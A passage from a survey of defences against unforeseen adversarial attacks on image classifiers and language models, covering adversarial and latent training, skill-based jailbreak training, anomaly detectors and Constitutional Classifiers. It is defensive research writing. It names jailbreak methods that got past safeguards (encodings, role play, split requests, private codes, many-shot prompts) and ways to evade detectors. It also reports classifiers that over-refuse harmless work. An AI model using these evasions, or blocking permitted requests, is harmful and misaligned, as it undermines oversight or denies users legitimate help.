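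Most of these attempts adapt a procedure that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out for image classifiers. On small photographs, they let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, and trained as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and move each one to a random point within the limit.
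2. Use the gradient to work out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and move every pixel 2 levels in that direction.
3. Bring any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered photographs, keeping the correct labels.
5. Go on to the next batch, searching afresh against the adjusted weights.

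The first three steps estimate the worst case in the training formula, and the fourth reduces it. By Danskin's theorem, reducing the loss at the worst point also reduces the worst-case loss, provided the function is smooth and the search finds the exact worst point. Neural networks of this kind aren't smooth everywhere and the search is only approximate, but the loss on the altered photographs still fell steadily.

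If a developer trains on a fixed collection of evasion examples instead of searching for new ones as the model changes, the examples may soon target weaknesses that the model no longer has. In the earlier example with two models, the concentrated attack defeats model 1. Training only on stored copies of that attack could lead to model 2, which withstands all of them but fails against the diffuse attack. A search that could use either attack would find the diffuse one as the weights approached those of model 2, and training would then push the weights back towards the average of the two models, which withstands both attacks.

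The search for training examples also has to be thorough. When Mądry and colleagues allowed large changes but searched with only one big step, the examples were so alike that the networks learned to resist only those, and examples found by a longer search still fooled the networks. Even their best network for photographs, trained with seven steps, classified 50.0% of images correctly under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one.

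To see whether much better attacks might exist within the limit, the researchers restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses the search reached were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands this search will withstand any attack that relies on gradients and obeys the same limit. If they are right, the training covers many new methods of making adversarial inputs, but not new kinds of change to the input.

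### Changes to images that nobody trained on

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of six attacks that change images in ways the classifier did not meet in training. Three add fog, snow or patterned noise, shaped to mislead the classifier. The other three warp the image, alter its compressed JPEG form, or change it within a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, not on the largest one.

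A classifier's score against an attack is its total accuracy over six strengths of that attack, divided by the total for the best classifiers trained against that attack, and multiplied by 100. A score of 50 means the classifier is half as accurate as one a defender could have trained by knowing the attack in advance.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers on photographs in 100 categories. The table shows some of the classifiers trained on pixel changes up to a fixed limit.

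| Pixel limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score against pixel changes | Average score against the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training helped a good deal against attacks left out of training. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 improved the score on the known attack but lowered the average on the others, so a developer who tested only the known attack would have chosen 16 and been less protected against the rest. Limiting the Euclidean length of the change worked better. Its best average on the held-out attacks was 50.7, still only about half of what knowing each attack would have given.

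### Limiting how different a picture looks

Fog, warping and recolouring change the pixels in very different ways, but a subtle version of each leaves the picture looking almost the same. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) therefore assumed that the unknown attack would be hard for a person to see, and trained models against every change below a certain level of visibility.

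A person can't judge every image during training, so they used a neural network as a substitute. As an image passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Write φ(x) for all the activations that image x produces, scaled so that large layers do not dominate. The perceptual distance between two images is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖,

and perceptual adversarial training searches for the most damaging x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. To check this distance against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Across about 14,000 answers, the share who saw a difference had a correlation of 0.94 with the distance.

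They then tested classifiers on photographs in 100 categories against five attacks, counting an image as correct only if the classifier got it right under all five. Perceptual training, which used none of the five attacks, achieved 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for training on changes of limited Euclidean length and 0.5% for training on changes of limited size per pixel. On a set of smaller photographs, one version of perceptual training did as well as training on all the test attacks at once (21.9% against 21.4%).

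The five attacks were not used in training, but nearly all the examples they produce lie within or close to the perceptual limit that the training assumed. In effect, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced a narrow set of perturbations with a much wider one that already included the test attacks. The wider set still excludes a sticker on a road sign, which is plainly visible. It was also too hard to defend completely. When the researchers attacked their best classifier with their strongest perceptual search, its accuracy fell to 2.4%. The 32.5% therefore measures protection against five particular attacks, and a determined attacker who makes changes just as hard to see can still defeat the classifier almost every time.

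Later work, such as Dai and colleagues' penalty on variation, has not removed the need to choose a set.

### Disturbing the model from the inside

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations instead of its input. If f is the model's early layers and g its later layers, the output for input x is g(f(x)). Ordinary adversarial training searches for the change d that does the most damage in g(f(x + d)), while latent training searches for the most damaging d in g(f(x) + d). It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite that change.

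Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, explain why searching a model's inner layers for faulty states during training might help against unknown attacks. These layers represent an input more abstractly than pixels or words do, and many different inputs may lead to the same faulty state. Searching these layers could find that state without finding any of the inputs. It can also find states that no real input produces, so some of the training may be wasted. The assumption is that the unknown attack will work through an internal state close to one the search has covered.

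Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier on 18 held-out attacks from an enlarged version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. They plotted accuracy under attack against accuracy on unaltered images and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Latent training improved that area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was only 1.1%.

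They also found cases where training did harm. Most of the image classifiers they trained on pixel changes became more vulnerable to the held-out attacks. With some settings, both ordinary and latent training further entrenched an existing backdoor in a language model. How well latent training worked also depended on which layer they disturbed, and a developer who does not know the attack has no obvious way to choose the right one.

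The 2024 experiments included no jailbreaks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later, targeted version that aims the disturbance at particular harmful behaviours. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a form of this method as a comparison. That form searches for a disturbance that makes a harmful answer likely and a harmless one unlikely, and trains the model to give the harmless answer despite the disturbance.

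### Why jailbreaks needed a different approach

Moving the search inside the model also avoids the difficulty of searching over text. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it cannot move a word slightly in the direction of the gradient, so it usually has to try many separate substitutions to find a jailbreak. Developers also have no good equivalent for text of the limit on pixel changes, because a jailbreak may rewrite the whole request.

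The developers of R2D2, a language model, ran the search anyway, looking for effective jailbreak suffixes (strings of text at the end of a request) throughout training. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) compares R2D2 with an ordinary version of Mistral 7B. Plain harmful requests succeeded 23% of the time against R2D2 and 45% against Mistral. Translating the requests into French nearly erased the difference (37% for R2D2 and 40% for Mistral), and with slang R2D2 did slightly worse (25% and 22%). Its training had covered suffixes thoroughly but gave little protection against these rewordings.

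### The recombination hypothesis

In the ICLR paper *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training has often failed on new jailbreaks partly because realistic threat models for text are hard to define. They propose describing the attacker's techniques instead. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks mostly recombine "adversarial skills" from earlier ones.

Suppose a user asks the puzzle assistant for a scene in which a retired spy reads the crossword answers to a colleague, one letter at a time, in code. The prompt may be new, but it combines old techniques, namely a fictional setting, a role, a division into small steps and an encoding. A model that had learned to refuse many combinations of these techniques might refuse this one too.

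To test the idea, the researchers analysed 32 attack papers published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills in each attack and compressed them into a sparse dictionary, a limited set of basic skills from which the others can be built. Language models wrote a readable description of each entry.

In its usual form, sparse dictionary learning represents every item as a list of numbers v and looks for building blocks d₁, d₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … that make

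‖v − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

as small as possible. The first term measures what the blocks fail to explain. The second penalises the use of many blocks at once, so most of the weights end up at zero. Suppose a dictionary has only two entries, fictional setting at (1, 0, 0) and encoding at (0, 1, 0). An attack at (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a mixture of the two, and they can explain it completely. For an attack at (0.6, 0, 0.8), the dictionary can explain at most 36% of the squared length, because most of the attack lies in a direction for which it has no entry.

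Dabas and colleagues found that a few earlier skills were enough to explain unseen attacks well, and that the explanations steadily improved as the dictionary covered more skills. The first finding is stronger evidence for their hypothesis, because the second is partly a matter of arithmetic. Adding an entry to a dictionary can't make the best available fit worse, since the new entry can always have a weight of zero. A defender needs to know how quickly the unexplained part shrinks, and whether it approaches zero or levels off.

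Their training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), applies this hypothesis. The model trains on varied combinations of the basic skills instead of separate examples of known attacks. Dabas and colleagues report that this substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, and that the model seldom refused harmless requests. They also found that robustness depended on how many skills the training covered, not just on the amount of data.

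A dictionary of skills gives the defender far fewer cases to cover than there are possible prompts, but still too many attacks to list. A hypothetical dictionary of 100 skills has 161,700 combinations of three and about 75 million combinations of five, and each combination can be worded in many ways. ASCoT therefore still depends on the model generalising from the combinations seen in training to the rest.

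In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) examined language models' activations at the point where a model begins its answer, which largely determines whether it complies or refuses. Families of jailbreaks with quite different wording produced substantially overlapping activations. When the researchers could use only a few training examples, choosing them to cover different activations worked better than choosing them for varied wording. These findings also support the idea that apparently new attacks have a lot in common, but they suggest that a dictionary of readable skills may separate techniques that the model hardly distinguishes.

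### How the hypothesis could fail

The 32 papers include only what researchers published. Researchers read each other's work, and slightly improving a known attack is easier than inventing a new one, so some of the recombination may reflect how researchers work. Attackers who keep their methods private may work differently. Broad skill descriptions also make the hypothesis easier to satisfy. Almost any jailbreak "presents the request in a misleading context", so a skill described that way would fit nearly every attack and help a defender very little.

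Even if a new attack can be correctly described in terms of old skills, that description may not be enough to train a model to resist it. When language models became able to read long prompts, attackers began filling prompts with hundreds of examples of a chatbot giving harmful answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites this "many-shot" jailbreak as an attack that exploits a new capability. The basic trick, showing the model examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, was not new. But a model trained only on short prompts would have had no practice with hundreds of examples, and developers could not have tested the attack on a model that couldn't read prompts that long.

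A new system component is a bigger problem, because it can enable attack skills that the dictionary lacks. Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which has opened a new weak point, according to *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026). A model may recognise a request as harmful early on, but its later reasoning may gradually lead it to comply. Some attacks also imitate or manipulate the reasoning. A dictionary drawn from attacks on models without visible reasoning could hardly have contained that skill. The same would apply if a model gained the ability to process speech or read web pages written by strangers. Researchers can add new skills to the dictionary only after somebody has discovered them.

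Even if the recombination hypothesis is true, a model trained on that basis may still be vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences mostly by tuning existing techniques, which fits the hypothesis rather well. An attacker who can try many combinations needs only one that the training failed to cover. Dabas and colleagues make claims about unseen attacks, but their summary of the results does not extend those claims to an attacker who searches an ASCoT-trained model for weaknesses. A multi-turn jailbreak may react to the model's replies, but it is a much weaker test than a search aimed at the defence.

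### Tests against an attacker who trains on the defence

Shah and colleagues show how much difference such a search can make. They compared two ways of teaching a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. Both assume that an unknown jailbreak will disguise a request that the model already refuses in its plain form.

In output-level training, the model learns to answer a disguised request as it originally answered the plain one, including the reasoning. Activation consistency training instead targets the model's internal activations. The disguised and plain prompts share no wording, but both end in the same few marker tokens, usually about six, just before the model's reply. At those positions, training reduces the squared distance between the model's activations for the disguised prompt and the original model's activations for the plain one.

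For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attackers succeeded nearly every time against undefended models. In the jailbreak tests, activation consistency training reduced their success to near zero on three of the five models. Output-level training protected the models less reliably.

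In the prompt-injection tests, which defence did better depended on whether the attacker adapted. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, one benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after output-level training and 29.6% after activation consistency training. The adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time after output-level training and 37.0% after activation consistency training. A developer who relied on the fixed attacks would have picked the defence that the adaptive attacker broke more often. Neither method was an effective defence on a small Gemma model.

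Some protection can therefore survive an adaptive attacker, at least on some models, though Shah and colleagues tested only one kind of attacker and gave it only limited training.

### Training without any jailbreaks

Developers may be able to prepare for jailbreaks without collecting any skills or examples. *Steering Beyond the Support*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes a defence that simulates the internal states of a jailbroken model. The defence combines the search used in adversarial training with steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged.

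The method first records the model's activations on harmful requests that the model refuses. The inner step looks for directions in which those activations could move away from refusal, without using any known jailbreak. It then extrapolates along these directions to simulate a varied set of jailbroken states. The outer step trains a steering rule that pushes such states back towards refusal and leaves the activations of harmless requests unchanged. The two steps alternate, so the simulated states become harder to push back as the rule improves.

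On three language models and six families of jailbreak, the attack success rate was mostly below 5%. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the internal directions that real jailbreaks take. This is some evidence for the method's main assumption, that an unknown jailbreak will move the model into a state reachable from refusal along one of the simulated directions. An attack that makes a request look harmless from the start might not move the model into such a state. The six families are "classical" ones, so the test used known attacks that had been held out of training.

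Steering has its own risks. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that a common steering technique, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations, consistently changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. The finding may not apply directly to the ICML method, which trains its steering for safety. But a model that already uses steering for tone or style would need testing with both kinds of steering in place.

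The results of *AttentionSwitch* (2026) are harder to reconcile with the importance that Dabas and colleagues place on covering many skills. This defence rescales a few selected attention heads in a language model, the components that determine how strongly one token influences another. When trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44% of attacks. When the training data also included hand-written and automatically optimised jailbreaks, it rejected 96.58%.

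The model may already have represented the harm in a disguised request and needed only a stronger connection between that representation and refusal. Alternatively, the test attacks may have been too similar to one another for skill coverage to matter. Testing against an adaptive attacker would help distinguish these explanations, because a defence that had only learned to handle an easy set of attacks should then fail.

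### What the protection costs

The table compares how each method affects ordinary use and what it requires. The accuracy figures and refusal rates come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Effect on ordinary use | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, small photographs | Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3% | Seven search steps before each update |
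| Perceptual adversarial training, 100 categories | Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 72.6% | Nearly the same time as ordinary adversarial training |
| Latent adversarial training, language models | Sometimes a severe loss of usefulness | A search through activations, and often a large dataset |
| ASCoT | Few needless refusals | A dictionary of skills and many combinations of them |
| Activation consistency training, jailbreaks | A loss of a few points on a test of general knowledge | About 100 pairs of requests and 100 harmless instructions per model |
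| *Steering Beyond the Support* | Harmless requests largely unchanged | Simulated states in training, and steering whenever the model runs |
| *AttentionSwitch*, plain requests only | 10.3% needless refusals | Harmful requests without jailbreaks |

For image classifiers, the loss of accuracy tends to grow with the range of attacks they are trained to resist. The classifier has to give the same answer over a larger region around each photograph, which leaves less room between categories. Mądry and colleagues found that this training also requires a bigger network. When they trained very small networks against a strong search for adversarial changes, the networks failed to learn to tell the categories apart and put every image in the same one.

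Needless refusals are the nearest equivalent for a chatbot. The *AttentionSwitch* figure of 10.3% probably comes from harmless prompts that look suspicious, because the same version accepted 98.5% of ordinary harmless ones. A nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a poisoning would therefore be refused often, while someone asking for recipes rarely would be. ASCoT's low rate is encouraging because training on attacks in many disguises could easily have taught the model to refuse anything with a fictional setting.

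Computation is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Each search step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary update, so training with seven steps takes about eight times as much as ordinary training. Perceptual training took a quarter of the time of training on every test attack at once. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training needs over 150,000 examples, and that training on general personality traits instead of particular harms achieves similar robustness with a thousandth of that number. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a method that reduces computation by training small adjustments to the activations and leaving most of the model's weights unchanged. Activation consistency training saves computation especially on long reasoning, because it compares a handful of positions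 before the answer begins, whereas output-level training generates and learns from hundreds or thousands of tokens for each example.

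## Can an unknown attack be detected when it arrives?

Even the broadest training leaves some attacks that work, so many developers also run a detector. The detector only has to flag that something is wrong, not work out the right response, but the defender still has to decide in advance what an unknown attack will look like.

### Scoring how unusual an input is

Anomaly detection is attractive against zero-day attacks because it needs only harmless data, not examples of attacks. The defender collects ordinary inputs, measures some features of each and fits a description of what is normal. Each new input gets a score for how far it departs from that description. The detector flags any input that scores above a threshold, which the defender sets so that a chosen share of harmless inputs, say 1%, would exceed it.

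A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applies to measurements taken inside a language model. It measures how far an input is from the average, but allows for measurements that normally rise and fall together. With two measurements, let a and b be the number of standard deviations by which the input is above or below each average, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

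score² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose a detector counts the words and letters in each prompt, and the correlation r between the two counts is 0.9 because long prompts have more of both. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average on both counts scores 1.03. A prompt that is one standard deviation above average on words and one below on letters scores 4.47, although neither count is unusual by itself. If the counts follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of harmless prompts, so the detector passes the first prompt and flags the second.

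A prompt with many very short "words" may come from someone who has put spaces between letters to hide a forbidden term from a filter, or from a parent writing a spelling exercise, and both get the same score. A harmful request in plain prose of average length scores close to zero. Setting the threshold on harmless data determines the false-positive rate but not the detection rate, which depends on how odd the unknown attack is. Zaro's two detectors of this kind missed most attacks.

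### Eighty attacks among ten thousand alarms

As in the earlier example of a network detector, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If a chatbot's detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and 100 of the million prompts it screens each day are attacks, it flags 80 attacks and 9,999 harmless prompts. Only about one alarm in 126 is real. In general, if p is the share of prompts that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

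pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%, or one harmless prompt in 12,500, for half the alarms to be real at the original detection rate.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how the defenders handle them. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, a day's alarms take 336 hours to review. If the system refuses every flagged prompt, nobody has to review them, but it turns away 9,999 harmless prompts a day, and the defenders may never learn that a new attack was among the refused prompts.

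A second, slower check can help a lot. If it confirmed 90% of the detected attacks and only 1% of the false alarms, 72 attacks and 100 harmless prompts would remain flagged. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a harmless prompt odd enough to trigger one will often trigger the other.

### Looking at the input

A detector that examines only the input can protect any model, including one whose workings the defender can't see. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, built one for images. CLIP is a model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a suitable caption get similar lists. Adversarial changes too small for a person to see still shift a picture's list, often in a consistent direction. The detector uses this as follows:

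1. The researchers write ten captions that describe tampering, such as "An image with unnatural texture".
2. They measure how well each of 200 clean images matches each caption, and put the ten sets of results on a common scale.
3. They find the weighted combination of the ten results that varies most among the clean images.
4. They score each new image by the same combination. A high score suggests an attack.

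"Zero-shot" in the title means that the detector does not train on attacked images. The researchers tested it with seven standard attacks on four image classifiers, and its average ranking score (AUROC) was between 0.85 and 0.93. On one classifier, it scored above 0.99 on four of the attacks but only about 0.78 on two others, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. On another classifier, it scored only 0.63 on those two. The changes these two attacks make tend to follow the edges of objects, whereas the other attacks add something closer to random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to.

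The CLIP detector does better than an older one based on the Mahalanobis distance. On one classifier, the older detector's average AUROC was 0.79 when the researchers tuned it to each attack and 0.39, worse than guessing, when they didn't. But known attacks influenced the CLIP detector too, because Krakover and colleagues chose its captions by hand, based on how well they worked on a validation set that included attacked images. Apparently small differences in wording mattered, since "An image with noise" made the list while "A noisy image" was useless. A defender can't check which captions will reveal an unknown attack.

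As with Zaro's detectors, a high AUROC doesn't show how many attacks the detector would catch at a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers also didn't test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. CLIP is publicly available, so such an attacker could search for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's score low.

### Looking inside the model

Differently worded jailbreaks can produce similar activations in a model, so a detector that reads those activations might notice an attack that the text conceals. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) draws its evidence from eight language models that processed prompts already labelled as jailbreaks or harmless.

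For each layer, the researchers stacked the activations into a three-way table X, arranged by prompt, position in the text and internal feature. They then approximated it by a sum of 20 simple patterns,

X ≈ a₁∘b₁∘c₁ + … + a₂₀∘b₂₀∘c₂₀,

where each a gives the strength of a pattern in every prompt, each b its strength at every position, and each c its strength in every feature. The symbol ∘ means that the three strengths are multiplied together for each cell of the table. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers per layer, and a small classifier learns to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts using those numbers. It did so well on all eight models, often from the early layers onwards.

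The researchers then used the classifiers to disrupt jailbreaks on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behavior removed. The system skipped any layer whose activations it classified as at least 70% likely to come from a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 and disrupted 8. The 78 include some jailbreaks that produced garbled text instead of a refusal, because the researchers counted both as successes.

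A false-positive rate of 6% would disrupt about 60,000 harmless prompts a day in the million-prompt example, although a sample of 100 leaves the true rate uncertain. More importantly, the test used known attacks. The classifiers were trained on labelled jailbreaks from the same collection as the test jailbreaks, and the test left out jailbreaks optimised by a program. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through tried to give the model a persistent new persona. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest training on a wider range of styles, which would again require examples of those styles.

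### An answer given for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model reached its answer in an unusual way. An image classifier may correctly label a photograph "airplane" because it detected the wings, or because a small checkerboard in the corner triggered a backdoor. The label is correct in both cases, so checking it won't reveal the backdoor. The defender records what happens inside the model on trusted inputs and flags any answer that seems to come from a different process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that this may not require a full description of each process, but it does require confidence about the boundaries between processes, which current methods don't provide.

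Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that their main difficulty was getting an anomaly whose cause they knew. To create one, they trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character with one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one of 16 others. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from the first group, then had to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart on hard questions with names they had not seen. In the stricter version, the detectors had no test data to learn from, which Johnston and colleagues compare to catching an anomaly the first time it occurs.

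The detectors beat chance on average but made many mistakes. Even in an easier version of the test, where they could also learn from unlabelled test data, the best method averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Arithmetic was generally easier than other subjects, where many of the Llama scores were close to guessing. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and switching detectors seldom helped with a hard task because they tended to fail on the same tasks. An earlier version of the test, with one name for each behaviour, had produced better scores, apparently because the detectors could recognise the name. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but isn't ready for high-stakes ones.

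*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that checks whether a new input depends on the same parts of the model as trusted inputs do. It doesn't compare activations, partly because an attacker can craft inputs that cause harmful behaviour while keeping the activations ordinary. Instead, it slightly changes the model's weights in many different ways. After each change, it measures the model's loss on a set of trusted inputs and on the new input, treating the model's original answer to the new input as correct. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the model, changes that raise the loss on one should raise it on the other. A new input is suspicious if its losses don't rise and fall with those of any trusted input.

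On image classifiers with backdoors, the method scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy, against 0.83 for the next best method. On language models with several kinds of backdoor, it achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when the model had been altered to disguise its activations.

Keenan and colleagues explain this by arguing that a backdoor must not disrupt normal answers, or ordinary testing would expose it. It therefore has to depend on changes to the weights that barely affect normal inputs, so the nudges can disturb the backdoor and the normal behaviour separately. An evasion example or a jailbreak needs no planted changes, because it exploits the weights that normal inputs use. The explanation therefore applies less clearly to these attacks, and Keenan and colleagues describe their own evidence on evasion examples as preliminary.

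### Recognising the harm instead of the attack

A detector can also check for an attack's result instead of its method. A user can disguise a request for dangerous information in many ways, but the attack succeeds only if the answer contains that information. For an agent, the result may be an action. If an assistant that is supposed to summarise a recipe tries to email the user's contacts, the action is suspicious whatever text caused it. This approach can detect an unknown attack, as long as the defender has anticipated the harm.

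Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a set of written rules that describe allowed and forbidden subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for instance, while helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not. They train the classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes prompts and answers for each category in the constitution.
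2. Programs vary this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and recasting it in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Another model uses descriptions of known techniques to invent further attacks.
4. One classifier learns to judge whole prompts. A second learns to estimate, after each token of an answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so that it can stop the answer partway.

The training therefore does use known jailbreaks. The harmless categories matter as much as the harmful ones because they teach the classifiers what not to block.

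Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result shows little about a detector that people could use.

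An updated version was much more practical. It refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone. One held-out set contained 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training variations, some of them entirely new. However, Sharma and colleagues used their jailbreak data to set the thresholds, so the test was not completely blind.

### What got past the classifiers

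In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a classifier-protected model answer eight forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports 339 participants who passed at least one question, and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included encoding the text, role play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones. The contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

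Later testing found two general weaknesses. An attacker could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately and have the model reassemble them. The attacker could also have the model answer in a private code, which a classifier checking only the answer would miss. Both methods disguised harm that the classifier was built to detect, but they also made the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that two such disguises cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two suggests that an attacker could find others that reduce accuracy less.

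The new version checks the answer together with the prompt, which makes a private code easier to recognise. It works in two stages to save computation. A probe, which is a simple weighted sum of the model's own activations, checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final score then combines the probe's score (weighted 55%) with the classifier's (45%). The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations, and its errors overlap less with the classifier's than a second classifier's would.

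| Version | Refusals in a million prompts | Extra computation | Result of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 440,000 | High | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Updated version, 2025 | About 3,800 more than without classifiers | 23.7% | Automated jailbreak success cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| Successor, 2026 | About 500 | About 1% | One serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours |

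Refusing 500 prompts in a million changes the base-rate problem considerably. If 80 of those refused prompts were attacks, about one alarm in six would be real. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, but the red-teaming results are less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with the 3.7 or so expected at the earlier classifiers' rate of discovery. Even if the new system were no better than the earlier ones, testers would have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none.

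Participants in a paid contest can also miss attacks that specialists find. Contest participants found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The price of a wide margin

Anthropic was more cautious with Fable 5 in June 2026, deliberately setting its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, since a jailbreak that only just gets past the classifier should reach only low-risk behaviour. Amazon researchers soon bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, the bypass reached only the margin, and weaker models could do the same. A new classifier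 blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost every biology request. In August it rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the new classifier catches harmful requests as reliably as Anthropic's checks suggest, most of the original blocking was unnecessary.

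These false alarms disrupt users less than outright refusals would, because the system passes a blocked request to a less capable model. But they can still make the stronger model hard to use for some purposes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to the weaker model. On one programming benchmark, it sent them to the weaker model every time.

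A wide margin also can't catch an attacker whose requests look like legitimate work. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks resemble ordinary biological research, and the same laboratory technique may help make a vaccine or a weapon. Defenders can look for patterns across many requests, such as an account that repeatedly sets off the classifiers, but a patient attacker may use several accounts or ask only questions that seem innocent on their own.

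### Attackers who aim at the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, warned early on against testing detectors only on attacks that were not designed to evade them. They examined ten published methods for detecting altered images. Some methods trained a second network to recognise these images. Others used statistical differences between altered and clean images, or measured how the model's answer changed after blurring the image or adding randomness to the network.

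Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors by searching for small changes that made the classifier wrong and also kept the detector's score below its threshold. Several supposed signs of an attack disappeared when the search was designed to avoid them. Some had also appeared only in simple images of handwritten digits, not in colour photographs.

Nobody would now defend a major system with those ten detectors, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed newer detectors of prompt injection in 2025, so the weakness has outlasted the older methods. The best argument for detectors is that they still constrain the attacker. Even in 2017, a detector that used randomness forced the attacker to make larger changes to the input, and the disguises that got past Constitutional Classifiers made the model less capable.

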